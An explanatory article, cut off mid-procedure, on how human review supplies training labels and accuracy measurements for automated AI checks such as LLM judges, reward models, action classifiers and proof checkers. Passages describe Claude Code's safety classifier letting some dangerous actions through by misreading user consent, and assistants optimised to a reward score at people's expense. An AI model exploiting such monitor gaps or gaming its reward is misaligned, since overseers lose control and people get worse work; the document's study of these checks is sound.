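# Human review as a source of labels and calibration for automated AI checks

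## What human reviewers do for an automated check

An automated check is a program that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of work without a person deciding that case. Organisations use these programs to grade chatbots' answers, allow or block commands that AI agents try to run, mark essays and verify mathematical proofs, because people cannot read everything that AI systems now produce. People still supply the examples that engineers use to train many of these checks. They also supply the verdicts that engineers compare with a check's results to see whether it works.

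Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant whether opened headphones can be returned. A second language model compares the assistant's answer with the shop's returns policy and marks it "correct", and an employee then reviews the answer. The employee may label it by recording a verdict, which engineers add to the examples that train the check. The shop may also use the verdict to measure the check's accuracy. After comparing a few hundred of the check's verdicts with those of employees, it can estimate how often the check errs. Or the employee may accept the answer by sending it to the customer, which commits the shop to relying on it.

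Labeling training data, measuring the check and accepting individual answers call for different items and different people. Borderline cases are good choices for training labels. Measuring the check requires a representative sample of the items it is used on, excluding any used in training. Accepting an answer applies only to that answer, and the reviewer must have the authority to send it.

Programmers using Cursor, an AI code editor, press Tab to insert a suggested edit into their file. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the company also uses that keystroke to reward the model in training and to calculate the accept rate by which it compares versions of the model. The keystroke therefore trains the model that makes the suggestions rather than a separate check. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Because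 the training aimed to raise that rate, the increase shows that programmers accepted suggestions more readily but leaves open whether the code got better.

A label can also be recorded when the reviewer does nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up for an open-source coding assistant, in which the software logs a suggestion as rejected if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. This produces a negative label even if the programmer has only turned away to answer the phone.

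Other projects keep the jobs apart. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, one author labelled 504 answers without seeing the verdicts of two candidate judges, and used the labels only to measure the judges and choose between them. *GRID* (2026), a system that turns security reports into networks of linked facts, by contrast combined two jobs. Three reviewers marked whether they agreed with a judge's verdict on 378 items, and the researchers converted each mark into a label and then used the labels to tabulate the judge's errors. For example, disagreeing with a verdict of "wrong" yields the label "right". The method is quick, but a reviewer who sees the verdict first may lean towards it.

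Reviewers can also approve things with little judgment. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex. If so, a check trained on those approvals would learn from many labels that reflect little judgment. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures how something performs against a criterion, from authorisation, which means deciding whether the grounds are sufficient for someone with decision rights to commit the organisation. Cheap software can multiply evaluations without improving those grounds. Hill also contrasts meaningful authorisation with nominal approval, where the person who signs cannot see the grounds or has no real power to intervene.

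### Where human judgement enters each kind of check

An LLM judge is a large language model given grading instructions in ordinary prose. It can start work without any labels. People apply their judgement when they write the instructions, for example by deciding what counts as correct and how to treat a half-right answer, and again when they measure how well the model grades.

A reward model depends entirely on human labels. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score, and that score then guides the training of another model. The score therefore reflects whatever the reviewers liked, for good reasons or bad.

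Classifiers sort items into a few classes, typically "allow" and "block". Jackson and colleagues describe one that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was using in 2022. It scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Their best guess is that it predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

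Anthropic built its action classifier for Claude Code by prompting an existing model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, staff wrote more than twenty rules about what to block, and users can adapt them. The classifier also reads the user's messages to decide whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. To measure the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. An employee who refused an action was only deciding whether to let it run, and the refusal later became a test item.

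Scoring engines grade work on a scale, such as 1 to 6 for a school essay. Developers fit them to the marks human raters gave earlier essays, so the engines reproduce the raters' standard and habits.

A proof checker needs no labeled examples, but a person has to specify what it should prove. In Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs as code, a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. In the manual's strictest procedure, a person therefore first writes the statement in a trusted file, and a separate program then confirms that the submitted proof proves that statement. The manual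 lists human error in the statement among the remaining risks.

Such errors are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that for powers n of 3 or more no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The code looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample. The kernel would at least reject any proof of it. A wrong statement that can be proved is worse, because it passes every automatic test while meaning something other than what the mathematician wrote. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes its title from this case.

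A valid proof may also cover less than a reader supposes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to a Xena post, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, proves Corollary 5.4. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups. The author regards the proof itself as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

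The essay scorer is the oldest of these tools. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist, developed Project Essay Grade in the mid-1960s, long before schools had the computers to use it. Training from human preferences took its modern form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips, trained a reward model on the choices, and used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. LLM judges became common after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader of other chatbots. The models in those experiments are now long out of date.

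### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

Suppose the shop runs its check on 1,000 answers, 800 of them good and 200 bad. The share of good answers, 0.8, is the base rate. The check's sensitivity, the share of good answers it accepts, is 0.9, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects, is 0.7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates in its simulations, as a realistic case of a judge that errs more in one direction than the other.

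| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Bad answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The check accepts 780 answers, or 78%. Of those, 60 are bad, which is 7.7%. In general:

share accepted = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

bad share of what is accepted = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) ÷ share accepted

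The share of bad answers that get through, 30%, describes the check, but the share of accepted answers that are bad, 7.7%, also depends on the assistant. If a worse assistant gives 200 good answers and 800 bad ones, the same check accepts 180 good ones and 240 bad ones. Now 57% of the accepted answers are bad, although the check's error rates are the same. In practice, the error rates might change too if the worse assistant makes different kinds of mistakes. The figures for *GRID* also depend on the mix of right and wrong links. Among the links that the judge had marked right in one part of the test, reviewers called 12.4% wrong.

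Anthropic treats a blocked action as the "positive", which is the opposite of the convention used here. Its classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and lets through 17% of dangerous ones, so in the terms used here its sensitivity is 99.6% and its specificity is 83%. The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 9% to 30%. At a base rate of one dangerous action in a thousand, the classifier would let 170 dangerous actions run out of a million actions in total. It would block 830 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be false alarms.

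### One verdict and a score over many

The shop can use the check to judge single answers or to score the assistant as a whole. The check misjudges 140 answers in this run, but its overall score of 78% is close to the true 80% because the 80 good answers it rejects nearly offset the 60 bad ones it accepts.

Lee and colleagues calculate that the two kinds of error cancel when the base rate of good answers is (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which for this check is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. At that rate, the reported score matches the true share of good answers on average, even though 150 of every 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The reported score is too high when the base rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. An assistant that never gave a good answer would still score 30%.

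A check can also be reliable for single verdicts but not for scores. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a language model judged attempts to combine two programmers' clashing edits. Over 292 cases with human labels, it accepted none of the bad merges and only 64.6% of the good ones. Its "acceptable" verdicts therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but its totals are far too low. A tool that was right 80% of the time would score about 52%, so the paper treats the judge's rates as lower bounds. Other versions of the judge may not deserve the same trust. One variant, tested on 20 cases of one type from a separate sample, accepted two of the four bad merges.

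False accepts inflate a score. In *The RAT* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents before they answer, the automated judges reliably recognised good results but also passed many bad ones, so the success rates were too high. Even a large number of these verdicts could not replace a modest number of human ones.

Comparing two systems requires less of a check than measuring how good either one is. If the shop's check has the same error rates for two assistants, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.6 points to the score (0.9 − 0.3), so a real gap of ten points appears as six and the order stays the same. *Damage Predicts Recovery* supports this, because replacing one judge with the other raised the absolute scores by four to fifteen points but left the direction of every significant comparison of interest unchanged. The order is reliable only while the error rates stay equal. A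 judge that favours long answers will favour a long-winded assistant, and Lee and colleagues show that raw verdicts can distort the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

These calculations rely on a reviewer's judgment of which 800 answers are good, and reviewers make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that sensitivity measured against faulty labels describes agreement with the reviewer. Researchers can correct for this only if they know the reviewer's error rates and the check does not tend to go wrong on the same items as the reviewer. Even small errors can distort the results considerably. Suppose the check is perfect and the reviewer mislabels 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer will call 230 answers bad, of which 190 are bad and 40 are good. Of those 230, the check rejects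 only the 190 that are bad, so its measured specificity is 83% instead of 100%.

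## Turning human judgements into training labels

An employee who reviews the shop assistant's answer about opened headphones may notice that it states the right rule, sounds curt and is a paragraph too long. A label records only part of that judgement. The format the shop chooses for the label determines which part, and an automated check can learn only from what is recorded.

### What each kind of label keeps

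| Form | Example | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Correct" | Whether the answer meets one standard | How good or bad the answer is, and why |
| Rating | 5 out of 7 | Degrees of quality | The reasons; one reviewer's 5 may also be another's 6 |
| Pairwise preference | "A is better than B" | Small differences, and qualities that are hard to put into words | Whether either answer is good enough to send |
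| Written rubric | 2 points for the right deadline, 1 for mentioning the receipt | The reasons behind a score | Anything the rubric's author did not think of |
| Marked passage | "within 60 days" highlighted as wrong | Where the fault is | The overall verdict, and anything the answer left out |

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with preferences by having practising lawyers use both on the same work. For each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write a better, a middling and a worse version. The lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. The preferences put the versions in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The rubric scores averaged 0.150 and took more than twice as long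 to produce. The gap is smaller for individual judgements, where the better version won 66.9% of the time with preferences and 54.2% with rubrics. LLM judges showed the same pattern.

The result depends on how the researchers made the worse versions. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, but if the prompts mainly changed the general quality of the writing, an overall comparison would detect that more easily than a list of specific points. A rubric's wording also matters a great deal. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people predicted which of two research reports readers preferred at close to chance. A language model rewarded in training for matching human preferences wrote a new rubric for each question, and these rubrics were right about 65% of the time.

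Labels in different forms are also hard to combine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes research in which the preferences implied by ratings significantly disagreed with those implied by rankings, for both people and AI. If the shop switches from ratings to comparisons halfway through a project, the old and new labels may not measure the same thing.

### From instructions to an agreed label

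Reviewers often understand instructions differently from the people who wrote them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers gave a labelling company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The reviewers still favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the model learned to copy. The researchers thought its summaries were fairly poor, although the reviewers thought they were good.

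For the follow-up study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained the reviewers more closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Reviewers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Taking the most common answer of three reviewers also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

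A majority vote treats all reviewers as equally good. Suppose the shop asks three employees whether one answer is correct. Ruth, a returns specialist, marks it wrong, but Ken and Sofia, who started last week, mark it correct, so the vote labels it "correct". *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) points out that novices who make the same mistake will outvote a single expert.

The usual alternative comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on patient records, and found a way to estimate how often each observer errs even when nobody knows the true answers. Their method weights each reviewer's verdict by that reviewer's reliability. Say that Ruth has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, and that Ken and Sofia have 0.6 for both. As before, 80% of the assistant's answers are good.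 The calculation goes as follows:

chance of these three verdicts if the answer is correct = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

chance of these three verdicts if the answer is wrong = 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152

probability that the answer is correct = (0.8 × 0.018) ÷ (0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.152) = 32%

The label therefore follows Ruth's verdict and becomes "wrong", with a probability of 68%. Her experience would not always outweigh the other two verdicts, though. If Ken and Sofia each had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, the same three verdicts would give a 77% probability that the answer was correct.

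The shop does not know these reliabilities in advance, so the software estimates them. It starts with the majority vote on a few hundred answers, counts how often each reviewer matches it, uses those rates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. A poor initial majority vote can lead to wrong results, so some projects include items whose labels they already trust. *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of video clips labelled for what a viewer can see and hear, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each reviewer's errors on that subset as a starting point.

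How much weighting improves on a majority vote depends on the reviewers. Raykar and colleagues simulated one expert and seven novices reading mammograms, and scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen malignant spot above a benign one. The weighted method scored 0.967 and the majority vote 0.872. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions diagnosed by biopsy, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.944 and 0.937. The weighted method had a larger advantage in the simulation because the simulated radiologists erred independently, as the formula assumes. Real radiologists' errors are related, since nearly all of them recognise certain cases, such as advanced cancers. Ken and Sofia may likewise have made the same mistake if both learned the returns policy from the same outdated leaflet, and the formula would then count it twice.

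The formula also assumes that a reviewer is equally reliable on easy and hard items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, a related model that estimates each item's difficulty but treats a reviewer's two kinds of error as equally likely. The paper recommends either model when annotators often disagree or when one seems biased. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) argues for a plain vote when there are 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because the more complicated models can treat noise as differences in skill.

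The probability attached to a combined label also needs some caution. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 sets of human labels and found that majority votes were right more often than the share of votes implied. Dawid and Skene's method was right less often than its probabilities implied, so the 68% in the example may be too high. Averaging the two methods and then rescaling the result on items with known answers gave an average calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the majority vote alone.

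Even imperfect probabilities are useful for deciding where to spend reviewers' time. Facebook built a system called CLARA, which sends an item for another review only when its combined label is still too uncertain. It needed up to 20% fewer reviews than a majority vote.

The shop could now send Ruth, Ken and Sofia's case to an adjudicator, usually a more senior expert, for a final decision. The returns manager, as adjudicator, might find that the policy excludes in-ear headphones once the customer has broken the seal, and that Ken and Sofia didn't know about the exception. Adding the exception to the instructions is more useful than correcting the one label, though somebody should then recheck earlier labels on similar answers. If the manager sees only disputed items, mistakes that all three employees make will stay in the data, so it makes sense to send some unanimous ones too.

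### Three ways to build a check from labels

The most direct way to use the labelled items is to train a classifier on them. The classifier takes an answer and outputs a probability that it is correct, and training moves these probabilities closer to the labels. The labels can be uncertain. Raykar and colleagues suggest representing a label with a probability of 80% by ten copies of the item, eight marked positive and two negative. Ruth, Ken and Sofia's item would become about three copies marked "correct" and seven marked "wrong". The shop must then choose the probability above which the check accepts an answer, which trades sensitivity against specificity.

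Pairwise preferences call for a reward model, because no single answer in a pair has a label of its own. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

probability that a reviewer prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training uses a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the reviewer's choice:

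loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the answer the reviewer preferred)

Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 1.5, and a reviewer prefers A. The model had given that choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to the 62% probability the model had given B. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.31, so A rises to 1.31 and B falls to 1.19. The probability of the reviewer's choice rises to 53% and the loss drops to 0.63. If A had already scored three points higher than B, the model would have given the reviewer's choice a probability of 95% and the scores would barely have moved. In practice, training changes the model's weights rather than changing the scores directly, so the scores of similar answers shift as well.

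This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change none of the probabilities, so the shop cannot tell from a score of 1.31 whether an answer is fit to send. A reward model can pick the best of five answers even when all five are bad. To use it for accepting and rejecting answers, the shop needs a cut-off, and setting one requires some answers that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

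The third route changes the judge's instructions rather than the model. The team writes a rubric for an LLM judge, runs the judge on labelled answers, reads the cases where judge and label disagree, and rewrites the rubric. *AMARIS* (2026), which presents a system in which a language model proposes such revisions, gives the example of a rubric that rewards wordiness. The suggested revision deducts a point from any response longer than three paragraphs unless the user asked for a long one.

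Some of those disagreements will come from errors in the labels, which the shop should correct rather than teach to the judge. It should also test the final rubric on new labelled answers, in case the rubric has become a list of exceptions that fits only the original fifty.

When a language model writes the rubrics used for training, experts can still write the ones used for testing. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on rubrics that an AI system had written and refined over two rounds. On new health questions graded with expert-written rubrics, this model scored higher throughout training than the same model trained on a rival system's rubrics. However, a single language model applied the rubrics in both training and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly.

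### How OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, was for years the standard example of training from human preferences. The models are long obsolete, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling in unusual detail.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also told OpenAI which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking, then used their judgement to make the final choice. Among the 19 contractors who answered a survey, the largest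 national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

A contractor rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes for features such as made-up facts or violent content. The contractor then ranked all the answers to the same prompt. Each prompt had four to nine answers, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise preferences. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

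OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to speculate about how somebody might use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group without the test and did not use its labels for training. This group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the selection did not obviously make the contractors more consistent. The researchers also trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the contractors at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, and those of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time. Some of what the reward models learned therefore carried over to other contractors, although all the contractors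 came from the same labelling companies and worked from the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligned the model with this particular group and with the researchers, rather than with human values in general.

### What AI-made labels save, and what people still supply

Laboratories now combine several sources of labels. The system card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated internally, among other material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that workers hired through outside platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. These descriptions show that Anthropic still pays people for preference labels, but they don't show how many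 of its labels come from these people.

AI-made labels are attractive because they are cheaper and faster to produce than human ones. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time for *JudgmentBench* at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement, and a reward model may need millions of judgements. A language model can produce them in hours, without fatigue. In tests, *HyPAC* (2026), which divides items between AI and human annotators, achieved large savings while keeping the error rate below a target set in advance.

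In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of combining human and model labelling. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, in which a person or an automated system had already marked one answer as better. In the first stage, people checked a small set of "gold" pairs, and language models labelled many more "silver" pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. They trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. The second stage used only the language models and the reward models from the first stage, and brought the total to 26 million.

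To measure the human contribution, the researchers reran one round in different ways. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts recovered 0.9 points at little extra cost, so a modest number of human labels made the language models' labels considerably more useful. The language models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better on their own. The human labels also included some machine input, since reviewers could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

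The project also shows that many existing labels are wrong. About 14 million of the 40 million pairs failed the filtering. When the researchers swapped the "better" and "worse" answers in rejected pairs and added these pairs to the training data, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. That would be hard to explain unless many of the original labels were reversed.

Several AI annotators can check each other to some extent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers with Dawid and Skene's method, using 400 human labels to make initial estimates of each classifier's errors. Singer and colleagues asked eleven language models whether one sentence follows from another. The share of models voting for an answer differed from how often that answer was right by an average of 1.5 percentage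 points, compared with 16.9 for human crowds on the same questions. That result covers only one task, however, and language models that learned from similar text may well share mistakes that voting can't reveal.

People's judgement can also enter before labelling starts. In a 2022 method described in the survey of human feedback, researchers write a set of rules and a language model applies them to produce the feedback. The researchers thus decide what counts as better without comparing answers one by one. People also still write many of the rubrics and test questions used to check AI-made labels. If AI wrote those too, the labels and the test could contain the same mistakes, and the scores would not reflect them.

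### Two cases in which a label is not simply the truth

Experts can reasonably disagree about an answer. One senior lawyer may want a short memo that recommends a course of action, while another prefers a longer one that sets out every risk. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats the minority's preference as error and gives those lawyers less weight on other items too.

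If 60% of lawyers prefer the more cautious of two memos, a reward model learns to score it about 0.4 points higher, which accurately summarizes the vote. But a writing assistant trained to earn the highest score will then write the cautious memo every time, ignoring the preference of the other 40%. If the firm keeps each lawyer's label and reason, it can at least see that it has a choice to make.

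A change in instructions can reverse a label even when nobody makes a mistake. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Given a useful but risky answer and a polite refusal, a careful contractor could choose the answer under the first instructions and the refusal under the second, and each label would be correct for its instructions. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about rubrics and preferences, arguing that each method amounts to a definition of quality, so neither can serve as a neutral test of the other.

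Other answers do have a right label that the reviewer cannot work out. A reviewer who cannot follow a long proof may still have to choose between two versions of it, and may go by length, confident tone or neat formatting. Asking two more people will not help if they cannot follow the proof either, because all three may pick the confident version and their unanimous vote will look like strong evidence.

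The experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest how much support can help reviewers. When reviewers saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the type of task and on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. With the full procedure, in which reviewers had to use a search engine to check facts and an AI assistant to run code, the gain was 3.2 points. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the unaided labels may have added nothing. The experiment mixed easy and hard items, so it is only indirect evidence about the hardest ones. The better labels also depend on the tools. If the AI assistant misreads the result of running the code, the reviewer may well repeat the error.

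Sometimes an outside fact can determine the right label, as the biopsies did for the radiologists. When there is no such fact, "cannot tell" is a more honest label than a guess, and OpenAI let its contractors skip very unclear tasks. It also helps to use new reviewers for the final test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that testing a model with the reviewers whose labels trained it shows that the model pleases them, but not whether they were judging the right thing.

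### Tracing each criterion to a person

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that every criterion an LLM judge applies should be traceable to a person's action, such as highlighting a passage, writing a note, choosing a category or editing the wording. The criteria are "nuggets", single pieces of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. Her prototype is for evaluating systems that answer questions from documents.

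The expert first reads several systems' answers in random order, without the systems' names. In Dietz's example, about the avocado trade, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and adds a short note. The expert also marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model then turns the highlight and note into a clear question, which the expert can edit. A preview shows which answers would match the question, so the expert can reword it if it is too broad or too narrow. Finally, the LLM judge looks for every nugget in every answer and records the matching passage.

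The order of the steps is deliberate. If a language model proposed the criteria and the expert approved them, the expert might agree too readily. A single score for each long answer would hide the expert's reasons. Experts also tend to change their standards as they work, and the preview prompts some of those changes early, when they require little rework. If two people later dispute a score, they can find the nugget responsible and see who wrote it.

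Dietz describes the tool but reports no trial of whether it improves evaluations. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because experts wrote and reviewed the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* for each task individually, and the scores still barely reflected the intended order of quality. In the last step of the procedure, the expert compares the resulting ranking of systems with their own impression and may adjust the weights of the nuggets. This can expose a badly worded nugget, but it also allows the expert to keep adjusting the weights until their preferred system ranks first.

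## What agreement with human reviewers shows

Organisations usually justify replacing reviewers by showing that the check agrees with them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the routine. Researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample and compare them with a language model's ratings. If agreement reaches a chosen threshold, they rely on the model alone from then on. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

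1. The reviewers' verdicts are a sound standard for the task.
2. On a sample of items, the check matches those verdicts about as well as reviewers match each other.
3. The match will hold for the items and systems that the check judges later.
4. A check that matches reviewers this well also gives correct scores and rankings.

An agreement figure measures only the match on the sample. The other premises need evidence of their own.

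### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the check and the reviewer give the same verdict. It can be high even when the check is useless. Suppose the shop's assistant improves until 95% of its answers are good, and the check accepts everything. The check then agrees with the employees on 950 of 1,000 answers but misses all 50 bad ones.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement to expect if both sides gave out their verdicts at random, each in its usual proportions:

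kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The employees label 95% of answers good and the check labels 100% good, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ 0.05 = 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Check | Share of good answers | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
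| Accepts everything | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Catches 40 of 50 bad answers, rejects 40 good ones | 95% | 95% | 87.8% | 0.59 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | 95% | 89% | 83.3% | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | 80% | 86% | 66.8% | 0.58 |

In the last two rows, the same check with the same error rates gets a kappa of 0.58 when 80% of the answers are good and 0.34 when 95% are, although its percent agreement goes up. Kappas from sets of items with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

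### Agreement among people as the yardstick

An automated check's agreement with human reviewers should be compared with how well the reviewers agree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, a kappa of 0.512. It would be unreasonable to reject a check on this task because its kappa with a physician was only 0.51.

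*Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the grading criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To test this grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. These criteria cover matters such as when to send someone to emergency care.

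In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 judgements, in which 186 physicians marked a criterion "met" or "not met" across 29,511 cases. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. When two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them, so even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of the individual judgements.

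OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for finding the "met" cases and one for finding the "not met" cases. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the judgements but score only about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between the model and the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) scored a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, at 0.698 on the same cases, slightly above the 0.672 they found for the physicians when they compared each one with the others.

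These results support the second premise for HealthBench. They are weaker evidence on whether the physicians' verdicts are a sound standard. Only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 82% was unrelated to either the physician or the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases might therefore raise agreement among physicians a little, which would raise the standard a grader has to meet.

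A check that agrees with a reviewer as often as another person does may still be less accurate than that person. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts. A check that agrees with one of them 82% of the time would be right 92% of the time if it avoided all of that reviewer's mistakes, but only 72% of the time if it repeated them all.

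### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two agreement figures by eye leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Suppose Ruth, Ken and Sofia, the shop's reviewers, each judge the same 100 answers, and the check judges them too. The test then works as follows:

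1. Set Ruth aside. For each answer, see whether Ruth's verdict or the check's matches more of the verdicts from Ken and Sofia. Say that Ruth's does on 12 answers, the check's does on 8, and they tie on 80.
2. Count ties for both sides. The check does at least as well as Ruth on 88% of answers, and she does at least as well as the check on 92%.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ruth's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues recommend 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers.
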